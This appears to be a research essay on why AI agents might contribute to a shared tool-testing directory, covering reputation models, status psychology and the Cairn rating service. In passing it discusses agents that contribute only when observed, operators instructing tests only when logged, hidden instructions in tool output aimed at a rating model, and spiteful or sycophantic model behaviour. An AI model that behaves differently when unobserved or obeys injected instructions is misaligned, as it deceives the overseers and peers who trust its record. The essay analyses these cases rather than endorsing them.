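1. An agent that always tests gains *s* − 7 in every round. The game lasts 1/(1 − *d*) rounds on average, so its expected total is (*s* − 7)/(1 − *d*).
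2. An agent that never tests gains the full *s* for as long as nobody notices. After each round, the chance that the game continues and that it is still in good standing is *d*(1 − *q*). Its expected total is *s*/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)).
3. Testing pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying out gives (*s* − 7)(1 − *d* + *dq*) ≥ *s*(1 − *d*).
4. Collecting the terms in *s* leaves *sdq* ≥ 7(1 − *d* + *dq*), and therefore

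*s* ≥ 7(1 − *d*(1 − *q*))/(*dq*)

An agent could also skip only some of its tests. But it faces the same choice in every round while it is in good standing, so if skipping in one round doesn't leave it better off, skipping in any other round won't either.

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | *s* needed if *q* = 1 | *s* needed if *q* = 0.5 | *s* needed if *q* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
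| 0.5 | 2 | 14 | 21 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8.75 | 10.5 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7.37 | 7.74 | 8.47 |

If the others notice every missed test, the condition becomes *d* ≥ 7/*s*. This is the *c*/*b* rule again, with the test as the cost and a round of good standing as the benefit. When *s* is 10 and *d* is 0.8, agents will test if the others always notice a missed test, but not if they notice only half the time.

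The table also suggests that a long future can make up for poor monitoring. When agents expect 20 rounds, cutting *q* from 1 to 0.25 raises the necessary reward by only about 1 credit, because a free rider will probably get caught eventually and has a lot to lose. When they expect two rounds, the same cut raises it by 21 credits. Short-lived agents therefore need either close monitoring or very valuable rewards.

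False accusations make good standing worth less to honest agents. Suppose that in each round an agent that did its test has a chance *f* of losing its standing by mistake. The same steps then give *s* ≥ 7(1 − *d*(1 − *q*))/(*d*(*q* − *f*)). With *d* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.5, a false accusation rate of 10% raises the minimum reward from 10.5 to about 13.1 credits. If honest agents lose their standing as often as free riders do, no reward is large enough.

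A group might prefer to forgive an agent as soon as it runs its next test. An agent that is caught then loses only one round of benefits, and testing is worthwhile if *s* is at least 7/(*dq*). For *d* = 0.8, this threshold is still 8.75 when the others notice every missed test, but it rises to 17.5 when they notice half and 35 when they notice a quarter. Forgiveness therefore adds little to the required *s* in a well-monitored group, where it protects honest agents from lasting harm, but adds a lot in a group that misses most free riding.

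### Judging a refusal

An agent can also lose standing by enforcing the rule, because it has to refuse favours and others may hold this against it. Nowak and Sigmund's main model uses *image scoring*, in which a player's score goes up by one for each favour and down by one for each refusal. This is a *first-order* rule, since only the act counts. If agent A turns down agent B because B has never tested a tool, A's score falls just as it would if A had been selfish.

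Players who refuse to help low scorers therefore damage their own reputations. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Conditional helpers drove out players who never helped, then players who helped everyone gradually spread, which made never helping profitable again. Tewolde and colleagues classify those who help everyone as second-order free riders, because they leave it to others to refuse low scorers.

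A *second-order* rule also considers the reputation of the person the player helped or refused, and a *third-order* rule adds the player's own earlier reputation. *The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006) builds on the same authors' earlier search through all rules of this kind. Each reputation is either good or bad, so the act and the two reputations can combine in eight ways, which gives 256 rules for assigning the next reputation. Only eight of these could sustain a high level of cooperation that other strategies could not invade, even when players sometimes made mistakes.

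The eight rules agree on the most important cases. A player who refuses to help someone in good standing becomes bad, a good player can refuse someone bad and stay good, and a bad player can recover by helping someone good. The rules differ mainly over whether it is wrong to help someone bad. The table compares two of the eight rules with image scoring, simplified to good and bad standing.

| What the player did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
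|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a player in good standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a player in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a player in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a player in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good |

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculated the value of a good reputation. Under a second-order rule, when players help only those in good standing, a good reputation is worth exactly one extra benefit *b* in the long run, because a player's next act as giver replaces its old reputation. Without errors, a player therefore gains by helping whenever *b* exceeds the cost of helping, *c*. Errors increase the benefit required. For example, if under stern judging 5% of reputations come out wrong, 5% of intended favours fail, and observers mistake a quarter of refusals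 for help, the benefit must be at least 1.56 times the cost.

These results assume that all players agree on who is good and who is bad. Panchanathan and Boyd assume this too, and they add a second-order rule that lets a Shunner refuse to help a free rider without losing its standing. With image scoring, their solution to second-order free riding would hurt the Shunner's reputation, because any refusal to help counts against the player who refuses.

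Researchers disagree about how far people follow such rules. Tewolde and colleagues write that first-order rules seem to explain human behaviour better. Glynatsi and colleagues think that people largely act as the leading eight require, but they describe the evidence on justified refusals as mixed. People may find it hard to remember who refused whom and why, but software agents could look it up if the directory's log includes refusals and the standing of the agent refused.

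### Prizes for the top few

In all these models, everyone who contributes enough can be in good standing. A reward based on rank, such as status in Willer's sense, has quite different effects.

Suppose the ten agents have favours worth 90 credits to hand out each round. If they divide these equally among all agents in good standing, each receives 9 credits' worth. This is just above the 8.75 required when *d* is 0.8 and monitoring is perfect, so all ten have a reason to test.

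Suppose they instead give 30 credits each to the three agents with the most tests to date. The third agent has 40 tests and the fourth has 25. Even if the third agent stops testing, the fourth needs 16 rounds to overtake it. The chance that the game lasts that long is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. Holding a prize from then on would be worth at most 150 credits, so the fourth agent's expected winnings are about 4 credits, while its expected spending on tests is about 34. It will not try, and the agents below it have even less reason to. The third agent can then stop testing too, because no one is trying to overtake it. The prizes may therefore motivate none of the ten agents, although the same 90 credits could have kept them all testing.

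Resetting the count each round would help if the agents were equally capable. If all ten test one tool and draw lots for the prizes, each has a 30% chance of winning 30 credits, which is worth 9 credits on average, and the test costs 7. But if three agents can test three tools a round and the other seven can test only one, the same three can win every time. The seven then have no reason to test, and the three can stay ahead without testing more than two tools each.

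Good standing gives agents no reason to do more than the minimum. When Nowak and Sigmund let players take their own scores into account, the most successful strategy was to stop helping once their score was just high enough for them to receive help. When only some of the other players saw each act, players did better by building up a reserve of goodwill. A group that rewards good standing therefore has to set the requirement at the level of contribution it wants, whereas competition for rank can push the leaders well beyond that level as long as their rivals are close behind.

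## Why an AI agent would want a good reputation

Mutual favours can make a good reputation worth earning. But people often seem to want respect even when it brings no favours. If so, human groups can reward members with respect alone, which takes little effort to give but may not motivate AI agents.

### Whether people want status for itself

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed evidence from psychology, economics, public health and other fields. They set four criteria for calling a motive fundamental:

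1. Satisfying it affects people's long-term well-being and health, and not only their mood.
2. It leads to many kinds of behaviour. People who want status should keep track of who has it, work to gain it, prefer groups that offer it and react strongly when they might lose it.
3. It does not derive from some other motive, as a child's wish for ice cream derives from hunger.
4. It appears in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, though its strength can vary.

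The desire for status does well on the first criterion. In one set of studies, people with higher status among their friends, colleagues or neighbours reported higher well-being, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. Business students became happier if their standing rose when they moved from university to a job, and less happy if it fell. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted long-term positive and negative feelings better than having other needs met did.

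The third criterion is harder to meet. Some psychologists think that people seek status only because they want others to accept them. Anderson and colleagues reject this, because status still predicts well-being after researchers control for how accepted people feel. But controlling for acceptance doesn't rule out that people might also want status for its privileges. High-status people have more influence and better access to scarce resources, and either could make them happier.

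Huberman, Loch and Önçüler (2004) note in *Status as a Valued Resource* that sociologists and economists have mostly favoured this second explanation. They tested it by offering people applause that could bring them nothing else. According to an early version of the paper, they gave 80 students 30 cards each and put them in groups of four. In the first stage, each player sent some cards to the experimenter, who mixed the group's cards together and drew one to choose a winner. In the second stage, the winner's chance of receiving $20 equalled the share of the 30 cards they had kept. A player who sent 18 cards was more likely to reach the second stage than one who sent 10, but then had only a 40% chance of the money.

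For some of the students, the experimenter announced the winner of the first stage and encouraged the others to congratulate the winner. These students spent 17.72 cards on average, compared with 16.09 for the rest. The students parted after the game, so the congratulations could not help the winner later.

They gave up little money. If the other three players spend 16.09 cards each, a player who spends 17.72 instead of 16.09 lowers their expected winnings from about $2.32 to $2.20. The whole increase came from men, who spent 19.70 cards with applause and 16.68 without it, while women spent about 15.3 either way. One of the women who won said the applause embarrassed her a little. So the experiment is good evidence that some people will pay for recognition alone, but weak evidence that most people would pay much.

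### Gold stars, a mug and an ice cream

In *Competition for Trophies Triggers Male Generosity*, Pan and Houser (2011) added recognition to a public goods game. They put 152 students into groups of four for ten rounds. Each student received 20 experimental dollars a round, and every dollar contributed returned 0.4 dollars to each member of the group. Students then saw what the others had given, in random order and without names, and awarded one another approval points.

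In one version of the game, the points had no further use. In the other two, whoever received the most points in a round won an electronic gold star, and each star added 10 percentage points to their chance of winning a prize at the end. The prize was a mug in one version and an ice-cream bar in the other. A separate group of 30 students priced the two about the same.

| What approval could bring | Full contributions, all rounds | Full contributions, rounds 6 to 10 |
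|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 35% | 29.2% |
| Stars and a chance of ice cream | 23% | 18.8% |
| Stars and a chance of a mug | 54% | 48.2% |

Students gave more approval to high contributors in all three versions, but contributions stayed high only when approval could lead to a mug. Pan and Houser argue that this is because a mug can serve as a trophy, whereas an ice cream is soon gone. The experimenters handed out the prizes in private, so any showing off had to happen later. Again, the effect came mainly from men.

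Every version of the experiment included approval, so it can't show whether approval alone raised contributions. The comparison between the mug and approval alone is also less conclusive than the one between the two prizes. The mug significantly raised the frequency of full contributions, but its effect on the average contribution fell just short of statistical significance.

An agent that counts only credits would value two prizes of the same price equally. It would also consider a star not worth its cost, because contributing all 20 experimental dollars costs a player 12 of them, or 48 US cents, and a star is worth less than that unless the player values the prize at more than $4.80. Such an agent would need a motive other than whatever made the mug special to these students.

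### Four substitutes for a social need

An AI agent might behave as though it cared about its reputation for at least four other reasons. It may need a good reputation to get help, tasks or computing time. It may have learned in training to seek approval. Its operator may want it to be well regarded. Or agents with good reputations may be the ones that operators keep deploying. The table compares what these explanations predict with what Willer predicts for people.

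| Why the agent contributes | The score stops bringing benefits | Nobody is watching | The task is nearly over |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get help, tasks or compute | It stops once it learns this | It stops | It stops, unless its reputation is useful afterwards |
| It learned to seek approval | It continues while it still receives praise | It may contribute less | It changes little |
| Its operator wants a good name | It continues until the operator changes its instructions | It does what its instructions require | It continues if the operator has later tasks |
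| Selection favoured contributors | It continues, but later deployments include fewer agents like it | It may stop, since selection acts only on visible conduct | It may stop if nobody records the last steps |
| It values the group (Willer) | It continues, at least for a while | It continues | It continues |

An agent may want a good reputation because it helps with **getting help, tasks or compute**. This motive is the easiest to give an agent, because it needs only a goal and the ability to see that other agents can help, but it is also easy to lose. In the tool directory, even if the others notice every missed test, good standing must be worth 14 credits a round to make testing worthwhile when the chance of another round is 50%, and 70 credits when the chance is 10%. An agent near the end of its job will therefore stop testing unless it expects to use its reputation again.

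One run of an agent might also last only an hour, while the account that carries its reputation lasts for years. If the agent's only goal is to finish the present job, the account's later value gives it no reason to contribute, and its operator would have to supply one.

Training may lead a language model to act as if it wanted approval. The model first learns to predict human writing, which is full of people who enjoy praise, resent their rivals and behave better when others are present. It may act the same way when its prompt resembles such a scene. Developers then commonly train it on human ratings, which makes it more likely to give the kinds of response that raters preferred. This could leave it with a habit of doing what raters liked, even if it has no desire for high ratings.

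A habit of this kind should persist when the benefits disappear, since the agent never calculated them. It should also persist as the last step approaches. How strong it will be when nobody is watching is harder to predict. The habit might continue, but a model's training text also describes many people who slack off when they are alone, and raters who cannot check work can reward work that only looks good.

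The approval also comes mainly from users, not from other agents. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much models overpraise the people they talk to, a possible form of approval-seeking. An agent that wants to please its user may be a poor member of a group. For example, testing tools for the directory is a net loss for the user, who may prefer that the agent leave it to others.

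A company may want the agents it operates to be well regarded because this attracts customers or makes other agents more helpful. The people who run the company may also enjoy being respected, in which case their desire for status motivates the agents' contributions. In either case, an agent only has to follow an instruction to contribute.

Operators usually outlast any one task, so this motive stays strong at the end of a job. An operator that runs 50 agents under one name also risks the reputation of all 50 when one skips a test. But if the operator cares only about its reputation, it has no reason to pay for tests that nobody will see. It could tell its agents to run a test only when the directory will log it.

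Selection could make contributors common even if no agent changed its behaviour and neither agents nor operators treated reputation as a goal. Suppose that 10% of agents contribute at first. Other agents prefer to work with them, so each month operators deploy contributors at 1.2 times the rate of free riders. Contributors then make up 41% of agents after 10 months and 81% after 20. If reputation stops mattering after month 20, free riders regain an advantage because they cost less to run. If that advantage is 1.1 to 1 each month, contributors would still be in the majority 15 months later.

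This resembles Robert Frank's evolutionary account of human generosity. But other agents may see only a log. An agent that tests tools only when watched gets the same reputation as one that always tests them, and does less work. If agents can tell when they are being watched, selection will gradually favour those that test only then.

### Coming to care about the group

Willer's theory is more hopeful than any of the four substitutes. If being respected leads people to value the group, as Willer thinks his Study 4 suggests, they should keep giving for some time after the respect ends, and when nobody can see them. He notes that some people remain generous in experiments with no reputational incentives.

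Most deployed language models cannot learn in this way, because their parameters stay fixed during use. Praise can affect such a model only as text it reads, in the current session or in a saved memory. If the operator starts a new session without that text, the earlier praise has no effect.

An operator could save the praise or use it to train the model further, but would have little reason to. An agent that came to value the directory for its own sake would keep testing tools even when each test left its operator 7 credits worse off. A developer who wanted such an agent could train it to value collective goods directly, without waiting for other agents to praise it.

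Willer also expects people to care more about respect from an audience whose members have high standing and agree with one another. An agent that wants help would care about these things only as clues to how much help it can expect. It would therefore have no reason to value praise from a famous agent that never does favours, though such praise should mean a lot to a person.

### Rank without a payoff

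Some experiments have given language models a rank that brings no reward. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rate how positive film reviews were. Each copy then saw the other's rating and could revise its own. Barkett counted a move towards the partner's rating as deference, and ran about 500 trials for each set of instructions.

When Barkett described the two copies as equals, one deferred in 42.5% of trials and the other in 44.1%. When one was described as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee", the senior deferred in 24.1% of trials and the junior in 59.2%, even though neither gained anything from its rank.

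An earlier pilot suggests a simpler explanation for this result than respect for status. In the pilot, Barkett described only the partners' credentials and expertise, and the 6-point gap was not statistically significant. The later prompts also stated whose judgment should take precedence. Barkett concludes that the models were mainly following instructions about how to weigh two opinions. If so, an operator's instructions may influence such agents more than their peers' good opinion does.

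Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older and weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Giving the weaker model the senior role did not reverse the gap, because both models then deferred about three quarters of the time. Barkett takes this as evidence that differences in ability override rank. But the two also deferred about equally often without ranks, so the stronger model showed no special confidence. Two different models probably disagree more often than two copies of the same one, which gives both more chances to defer. All these models are small and old, and none of them had to sacrifice anything for a group.

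### Whether models value esteem

Research on how models respond to good and bad treatment makes a stronger case that they have something like a need for esteem. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites work by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders in which Gemma 3, an open model from Google, became increasingly frustrated and distressed as its answers were rejected over several turns. The paper argues that such states matter for safety because they affect behaviour, whether or not the model consciously feels anything.

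Models also show preferences in what they do. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found robust correlations between what models said they preferred and what they chose when they could move around a virtual environment. According to *The Pain Axis* (2026), several studies have found that models prefer some conversations to others. In a separate study by Black and Bloom, models responded to frustrating users by applying steering vectors to themselves. Steering vectors are patterns that change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity.

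Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, is more sceptical. He examines claims, based on three recent studies, that language models have states that work like pleasure, pain or emotion. In one study, researchers at Anthropic identified internal patterns for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening the pattern for "loving" made the model more sycophantic, so the patterns influence what it does. But the model used the same patterns to represent the emotions of users and of characters in stories. They may therefore be part of how it understands emotion in general, rather than a sign that it has emotions of its own.

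In another of these studies, Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations and asked which experience had made them happier. The answers were reasonably coherent, and more so in larger models. However, the researchers had pasted the conversations into the prompt as if the model had taken part in them. Williams argues that this kind of evidence does not distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgments or role-play.

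Even if Gemma's distress is more than role-play, it may not be about esteem. A user who rejects an answer implies both that the answer is wrong and that the user is displeased. A model might mind failing at its task without caring about anyone's opinion of it. Researchers could separate the two by having a user praise the model for an answer it knows is wrong, or insult it for one it knows is right. For now, there is fair evidence that models respond to how people treat them, but much less that they want other agents' respect.

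### Working without envy

An agent with no need for esteem might be a better colleague in some ways. Huberman and colleagues mention another of Frank's arguments, in which two workers each work harder than they would like in order to outrank the other, and neither stays ahead for long. An agent that does not care about rank would avoid this race. It could also accept a correction to its directory entry without defending the mistake.

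An AI agent that isn't insecure about its status might also be more willing to give credit. Hidden Brain's *BRAIN WAVES* newsletter reported on a set of 17 experiments in which people who felt insecure about their status were less likely to praise others for their ideas or hard work. Withholding praise hurt them, since giving it would have raised their own status. A reputation system depends on members acknowledging one another's work, so agents without this insecurity could make the system more accurate.

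Researchers can't assume that models are free of envy. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose how to divide points between themselves and another model. In one version, option A gave 5 points to the chooser and 7 to the other model, while option B gave them 4 and 1. A model that picks B gives up 1 point so that its peer gets 6 fewer. Each model could change its first choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what its peer had supposedly chosen.

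Llama-4-Maverick became more aggressive as the game went on, and chose options that hurt its peer even when doing so also hurt itself. In one exchange, a Qwen model gave up 4 points to lower its opponent's score. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B remained cooperative throughout, and Grok-3-mini mostly tried to maximise its own points. Such large differences suggest that envy depends on how developers train a model, whereas Anderson and colleagues expect a fundamental human motive to appear in nearly everyone.

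Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave models questionnaires about envy, and average scores on one of them ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. These scores are less convincing than the choices, because a model asked how it feels about a superior rival may simply be role-playing. The choices are also open to doubt, because the prompt described the game as an evaluation and kept mentioning who was ahead, so a model could reasonably conclude that it was supposed to win.

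Agents that feel no envy can still have a reason to act as if they did. If only the three highest-ranked agents receive a prize, an agent in fourth place gains by hiding the third agent's work. It would have no reason to do this if every agent that contributed enough could earn good standing. A lack of pride also has a drawback, because an agent that feels no shame will not mind if others see it free-riding.

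### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In neither Barkett's experiment nor the envy game could agents earn a reputation by contributing to a collective good. They therefore can't show which of the four substitutes is at work, or whether praise makes an agent value a group. An experiment based on the tool directory could do so in five steps:

1. Agents play several rounds in which testing tools raises a public score, and agents with high scores receive favours. Their operators' instructions do not mention reputation.
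2. The researchers then change one condition for each group. Some groups learn that scores no longer bring favours, although everyone can still see them. Others learn that the directory has stopped recording who tests, and others that the next round is the last. The remaining groups carry on as before.
3. The researchers repeat this with agents whose operators have told them to protect their good name. Any difference from the first set shows the effect of the operator's interest.
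4. They also compare versions of the same model from before and after its training on human ratings. If only the later version works for a score that brings nothing, the habit probably comes from the ratings. If both versions do, it may come from human text.
5. To study selection, they run the game over many generations. In some runs they copy the agents with the highest scores into the next generation, and in others they choose at random.

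Testing Willer's prediction would need one more comparison, between randomly chosen agents who are praised and others who get an equally long message that confirms the same facts about their work without praising it. All the agents could then contribute in secret, either to their own group or to a group of strangers. If praise makes agents value their group, the praised agents should give more than the others, and the extra should go mainly to their own group.

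A positive result could still be role-play, since a story about an admired teammate often continues with more good deeds. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* suggests checking whether models fine-tuned to change such states still differ from the original model when both receive the same conversation history. Here, the researchers would train one copy of the model on the praise, then give it and the original an identical history without the praise. They would also have to make the secrecy believable, because an agent that suspects a hidden log has the same reason to contribute as one that knows others are watching.

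## Recording who contributed, and under which identity

A group can reward a contributor only if it knows who contributed. In the tool directory, the group needs a record of each test, a judgment of how useful the test was, and a name that the tester will still be using when the rewards arrive. Such records are easy to keep in software, but agents can also easily change names or use many at once.

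### From a test to a rating

Suppose agent A writes an entry warning that a file converter fails on files larger than 10 megabytes. The directory's log shows that A submitted the entry, but not whether A tested the converter, guessed, or copied the warning from elsewhere. The other agents may not find out whether the warning is correct until one of them uses the converter.

To credit the entry to A, the directory has to tell A apart from other agents. A can sign the entry with a cryptographic key, which proves that the author held that key. The directory also has to recognise when two reports concern the same tool. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) describe Cairn, a public service they built where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. To match reports about the same resource, Cairn treats two web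 addresses as equivalent if they differ only in details such as the sort order of the results.

Next, someone has to judge the benefit. Cairn's users score a resource from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), following a written description of each level. They weight each rating 1 if they used the resource and 0.5 if they only inspected it. For agents that run in the coding program Claude Code, a small language model can do the rating. It reads each tool call with an excerpt of the result, then writes a score and its reasons. The excerpt might contain hidden instructions meant to sway the model. The scale assigns a 0 to any such attempt, but the model still has to spot it.

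Scores from different judges seem to agree fairly well. When Chard and colleagues had a second model re-rate 3,306 comments by AI agents, its scores correlated at 0.85 with the first model's. The scores differed most for comments of middling quality.

Ratings of this kind may miss much of a directory entry's value. A's warning is most useful to an agent that reads it and so never tries the converter on a large file, but that agent has no failure to report. An average rating also doesn't show how much an agent has contributed. If the group wants one test per agent per round, it has to count tests as well as judge them.

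### How Cairn calculates a score

Cairn keeps two numbers for each entity, α for good evidence and β for bad evidence. Both start at 1. (They are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion.) When a rating *r* with weight *w* arrives, Cairn updates the score in five steps:

1. It fades the old evidence. The amounts by which α and β exceed 1 halve every three days.
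2. It adds *wr* to α and *w*(1 − *r*) to β.
3. It calculates the mean, α/(α + β).
4. It adds up the remaining evidence, *n* = (α − 1) + (β − 1), and sets its confidence to *n*/(*n* + 3).
5. It publishes confidence × mean + (1 − confidence) × 0.5.

The last step pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. Suppose agent A gets three perfect ratings on its first day and a rating of 0 three days later, all with full weight.

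| Time | α | β | Mean | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rating | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Day 0, after three perfect ratings | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Day 3, before the next rating | 2.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Day 3, after a rating of 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Day 6, with no further ratings | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

By day 6, Cairn would leave A out of its recommendations because its confidence has fallen below 0.3. It would still show the score to anyone who asked about A by name.

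The formula limits how much a single rater can change a score. One rating of 0 lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. But the formula also favours agents that others use often. An agent that receives one perfect rating a day never scores above about 0.72, whereas one that receives ten perfect ratings a day reaches about 0.95. If agents choose partners by score, the busier agent will get even busier. Reid and colleagues call this *reputation capture*, in which agents with high standing attract more interactions, and therefore more ratings, whatever their quality. An agent that rarely contributes, but runs difficult and valuable tests when it does, would have a mediocre score.

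### Liars, slanderers and agents that turn bad

Chard and colleagues tested the formula in simulations where agents repeatedly chose, used and rated other agents. They set the constant in step 4 to 5 instead of 3, which makes scores more conservative. When some agents gave wrong answers at a fixed rate and everyone rated honestly, final scores differed from the agents' true accuracy by only 0.017 on average.

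Agents that always gave wrong answers were easy to detect as long as others kept using them. Detection accuracy (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with high scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents dealt only with partners whose score and confidence were above fixed thresholds, because they stopped using the suspicious agents and so didn't produce the evidence needed to identify them. A group that enforces contributions by shunning therefore needs some other way to check on the agents it shuns, or it will have little evidence about whether they have improved.

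Other agents used camouflage, giving correct answers for a while and then wrong ones. The system detected 95% of them within the simulated period, and the rest of the agents then mostly avoided them. But as the evidence against them faded, they came back into use and could do harm again until the system detected them once more.

Attacks on the ratings themselves worked once there were enough attackers. Colluders gave one another perfect ratings and everyone else 0, while slanderers rated everyone 0. The system coped with both while they were a minority, but as slanderers approached half the population, it wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents. An honest majority may be a reasonable assumption in a village, but is much less reasonable where one party can create a thousand accounts.

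Even honest ratings help only if agents can find them. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's real records for the tool that an agent had used in a given task. The right tool was among the top five results 65% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time when most of its ratings were bad. An agent that finds no warning about a tool therefore shouldn't conclude that the tool is safe.

### Why sacrifice reveals less about an agent

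In Willer's theory, a sacrifice earns respect because someone who cares little about the group would rarely make one. This reasoning mostly fails for AI agents. When agent A spends 10 credits on a test, its operator pays. The agent gives up no savings, comfort or free time, and it may have run the test only because it was instructed to.

Suppose half the members of a human group care about the group. If 80% of those who care make a certain sacrifice and only 10% of the others do, seeing someone make it raises the chance that they care from 50% to 89%. Suppose instead that half of a group of agents somehow value the group, but operators' instructions determine which agents run tests. If 70% of the agents that value the group run tests and 70% of the others do too, seeing an agent run one leaves the chance that it values the group at 50%, however many resources the test uses.

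The expense may reveal something about the operator, who does pay it. An operator that pays for tests that help its competitors may value the group, or may want a good reputation. The size of the sacrifice depends on what the operator can spare, as it did for the two workers who each gave $50 to a strike fund. Ten credits might be a lot for a student and very little for a large company, but other agents seldom know an operator's budget.

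An agent can also easily waste money. Operators usually pay for language models by the token, a short piece of text. An agent that uses 50,000 tokens on a test isn't more devoted than one that uses 5,000, and may just be less capable. Cairn treats heavy token use as a fault. Two of the seven qualities it lets users rate are how few tokens a resource uses and how little of the user's working memory it fills. These ratings mostly measure burdens on the user, so low marks don't penalise sacrifice by the provider. But they fit operators' desire for good results at a low price. If a group of agents honoured expense, it would get expensive tests, whether or not they were good.

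Agents can still use a record to predict what another agent will do. If A has written 40 accurate entries, it will probably write an accurate 41st, as long as its model, instructions, tools and incentives stay the same. Indirect reciprocity requires only that the others know what A did, not its motive, when they decide whether to help it.

Motives matter when circumstances change. Someone who makes sacrifices for a strike fund because they care about their colleagues will probably help them in other ways too. But an agent whose instructions cover only testing tools may refuse to share computing time, even after months of diligent testing. A group of agents should therefore be careful about treating a good record at one task as evidence about another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests a suitable format, in which an agent's reputation is a collection of digitally signed statements from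 different issuers. One statement might confirm that the agent tests tools reliably and another that it pays its debts.

### Instance, model, account or operator

A person's reputation belongs to one body with one life, whereas an AI agent has parts that its operator can replace separately. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) distinguishes an agent's identity, meaning its stated properties and commitments, from its memory and from the "body" of procedures it acts with. The model and the computer it runs on are replaceable. The designers of a reputation system have to decide which of these parts, or which person behind them, its scores describe.

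| What carries the reputation | What the record covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instance (one running copy) | Conduct during this run | It ends with the task |
| Model version | Conduct of all agents that use the model | Operators share the credit and the blame |
| Account | Conduct under one name, through restarts and upgrades | An operator can sell it, abandon it or change what runs behind it |
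| Operator | Conduct of all its agents | Others may be unable to verify who it is |

When agents are short-lived, the instance is a poor choice of identity for recording contributions. *Synergy* (2026) argues that without a lasting identity, agents start every interaction as strangers with no history. Suppose the others notice every missed test. To make contributing worthwhile, good standing must then be worth 14 credits a round to an instance that expects two rounds, but only 7.37 to an account that expects 20. The lower figure applies only if the account's agent or operator plans that far ahead.

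A **model version** lasts longer, and its users quickly produce a lot of evidence about it. But if 1,000 operators share a model's reputation equally, an operator that pays for a test gets only a thousandth of the benefit of any improvement. The reputation is then a collective good too, and each operator has a reason to free-ride on it. Two operators can also give the same model very different instructions.

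Accounts avoid this dilution, but they can be abused when agents are copied. Ten copies of an agent might use one account that owes one test a round. If each copy collects favours, the operator gets ten times the benefits for a single contribution, so the group has to limit the favours each account can claim or require more tests as the account claims more favours. If the copies open their own accounts, they may all remember earning the original's reputation. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that two copies can have identical memories and give the same answers about who they are, even though only one is authorised to continue as the original. Memories are therefore weak evidence of identity, and a group should check the credentials of an agent that claims an old reputation.

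If an operator **wipes an agent's memory**, the public record remains and the agent keeps its standing. But the agent no longer knows that it has a reputation to protect, or whom it has promised to help, unless it looks this up or its operator tells it.

A model update can make a record misleading. An operator could build a good reputation with an expensive model and then switch the account to a cheap one. Cairn limits the damage by fading old evidence, so that only an eighth of it remains after nine days. The group could also lower its confidence in an account whenever the model changes, but an operator that had switched to a worse model would have good reason not to report it.

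The operator is the most sensible holder of a reputation when others can identify it, because it pays for contributions, chooses the model and usually outlasts any one agent. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, distinguish an agent's *protocol identity*, the identifier that others see, from its *economic identity*, the party that can be held to account. A permanent identifier provides only the protocol identity. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) would connect the two by requiring every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a cryptographic identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity before entering a market. Even then, scores for separate tasks would be useful, because a company may run one careful agent and one careless one.

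### Starting again under a new name

*Whitewashing* means shedding a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. So far, the calculations for the tool directory have ruled it out by assuming that an agent caught skipping a test loses its good standing, worth *s* credits a round, for life.

Suppose names are free and newcomers start in good standing. An agent that never tests can take a new name whenever it is caught, so it receives *s* every round. An agent that always tests receives *s* − 7. Skipping tests earns 7 credits more whatever *s* is, so no reward is large enough to deter it.

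The group can fix this by making newcomers earn their standing. Suppose each newcomer has to test for one round without receiving any benefits.

1. An agent in good standing that skips a test saves 7 credits.
2. With probability *q* the others notice, and with probability *d* there is another round. The agent then takes a new name and spends that round as a newcomer.
3. In that round it has to test as usual, but it misses out on *s*. Its expected loss is therefore *dqs*.
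4. Testing pays if *dqs* is at least 7, so *s* has to be at least 7/(*dq*).

| What happens to an agent that is caught (*d* = 0.8) | *s* needed if *q* = 1 | *s* needed if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It loses its standing for life | 8.75 | 10.5 |
| It returns under a new name in good standing | No *s* is enough | No *s* is enough |
| It returns under a new name and tests for one round without benefits | 8.75 | 17.5 |

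One unpaid round fully restores the old threshold when the others always notice. At *s* = 8.75, an agent that returns as a newcomer spends 7 credits in its first round and can expect to gain 7 in later rounds, so it does no better than by staying away. When the others notice only half the time, good standing has to be worth more, which also makes returning more attractive. The threshold is the same as for a group that forgives an agent after one test, because a group can't treat a known free rider worse than a newcomer if the free rider can return as a newcomer.

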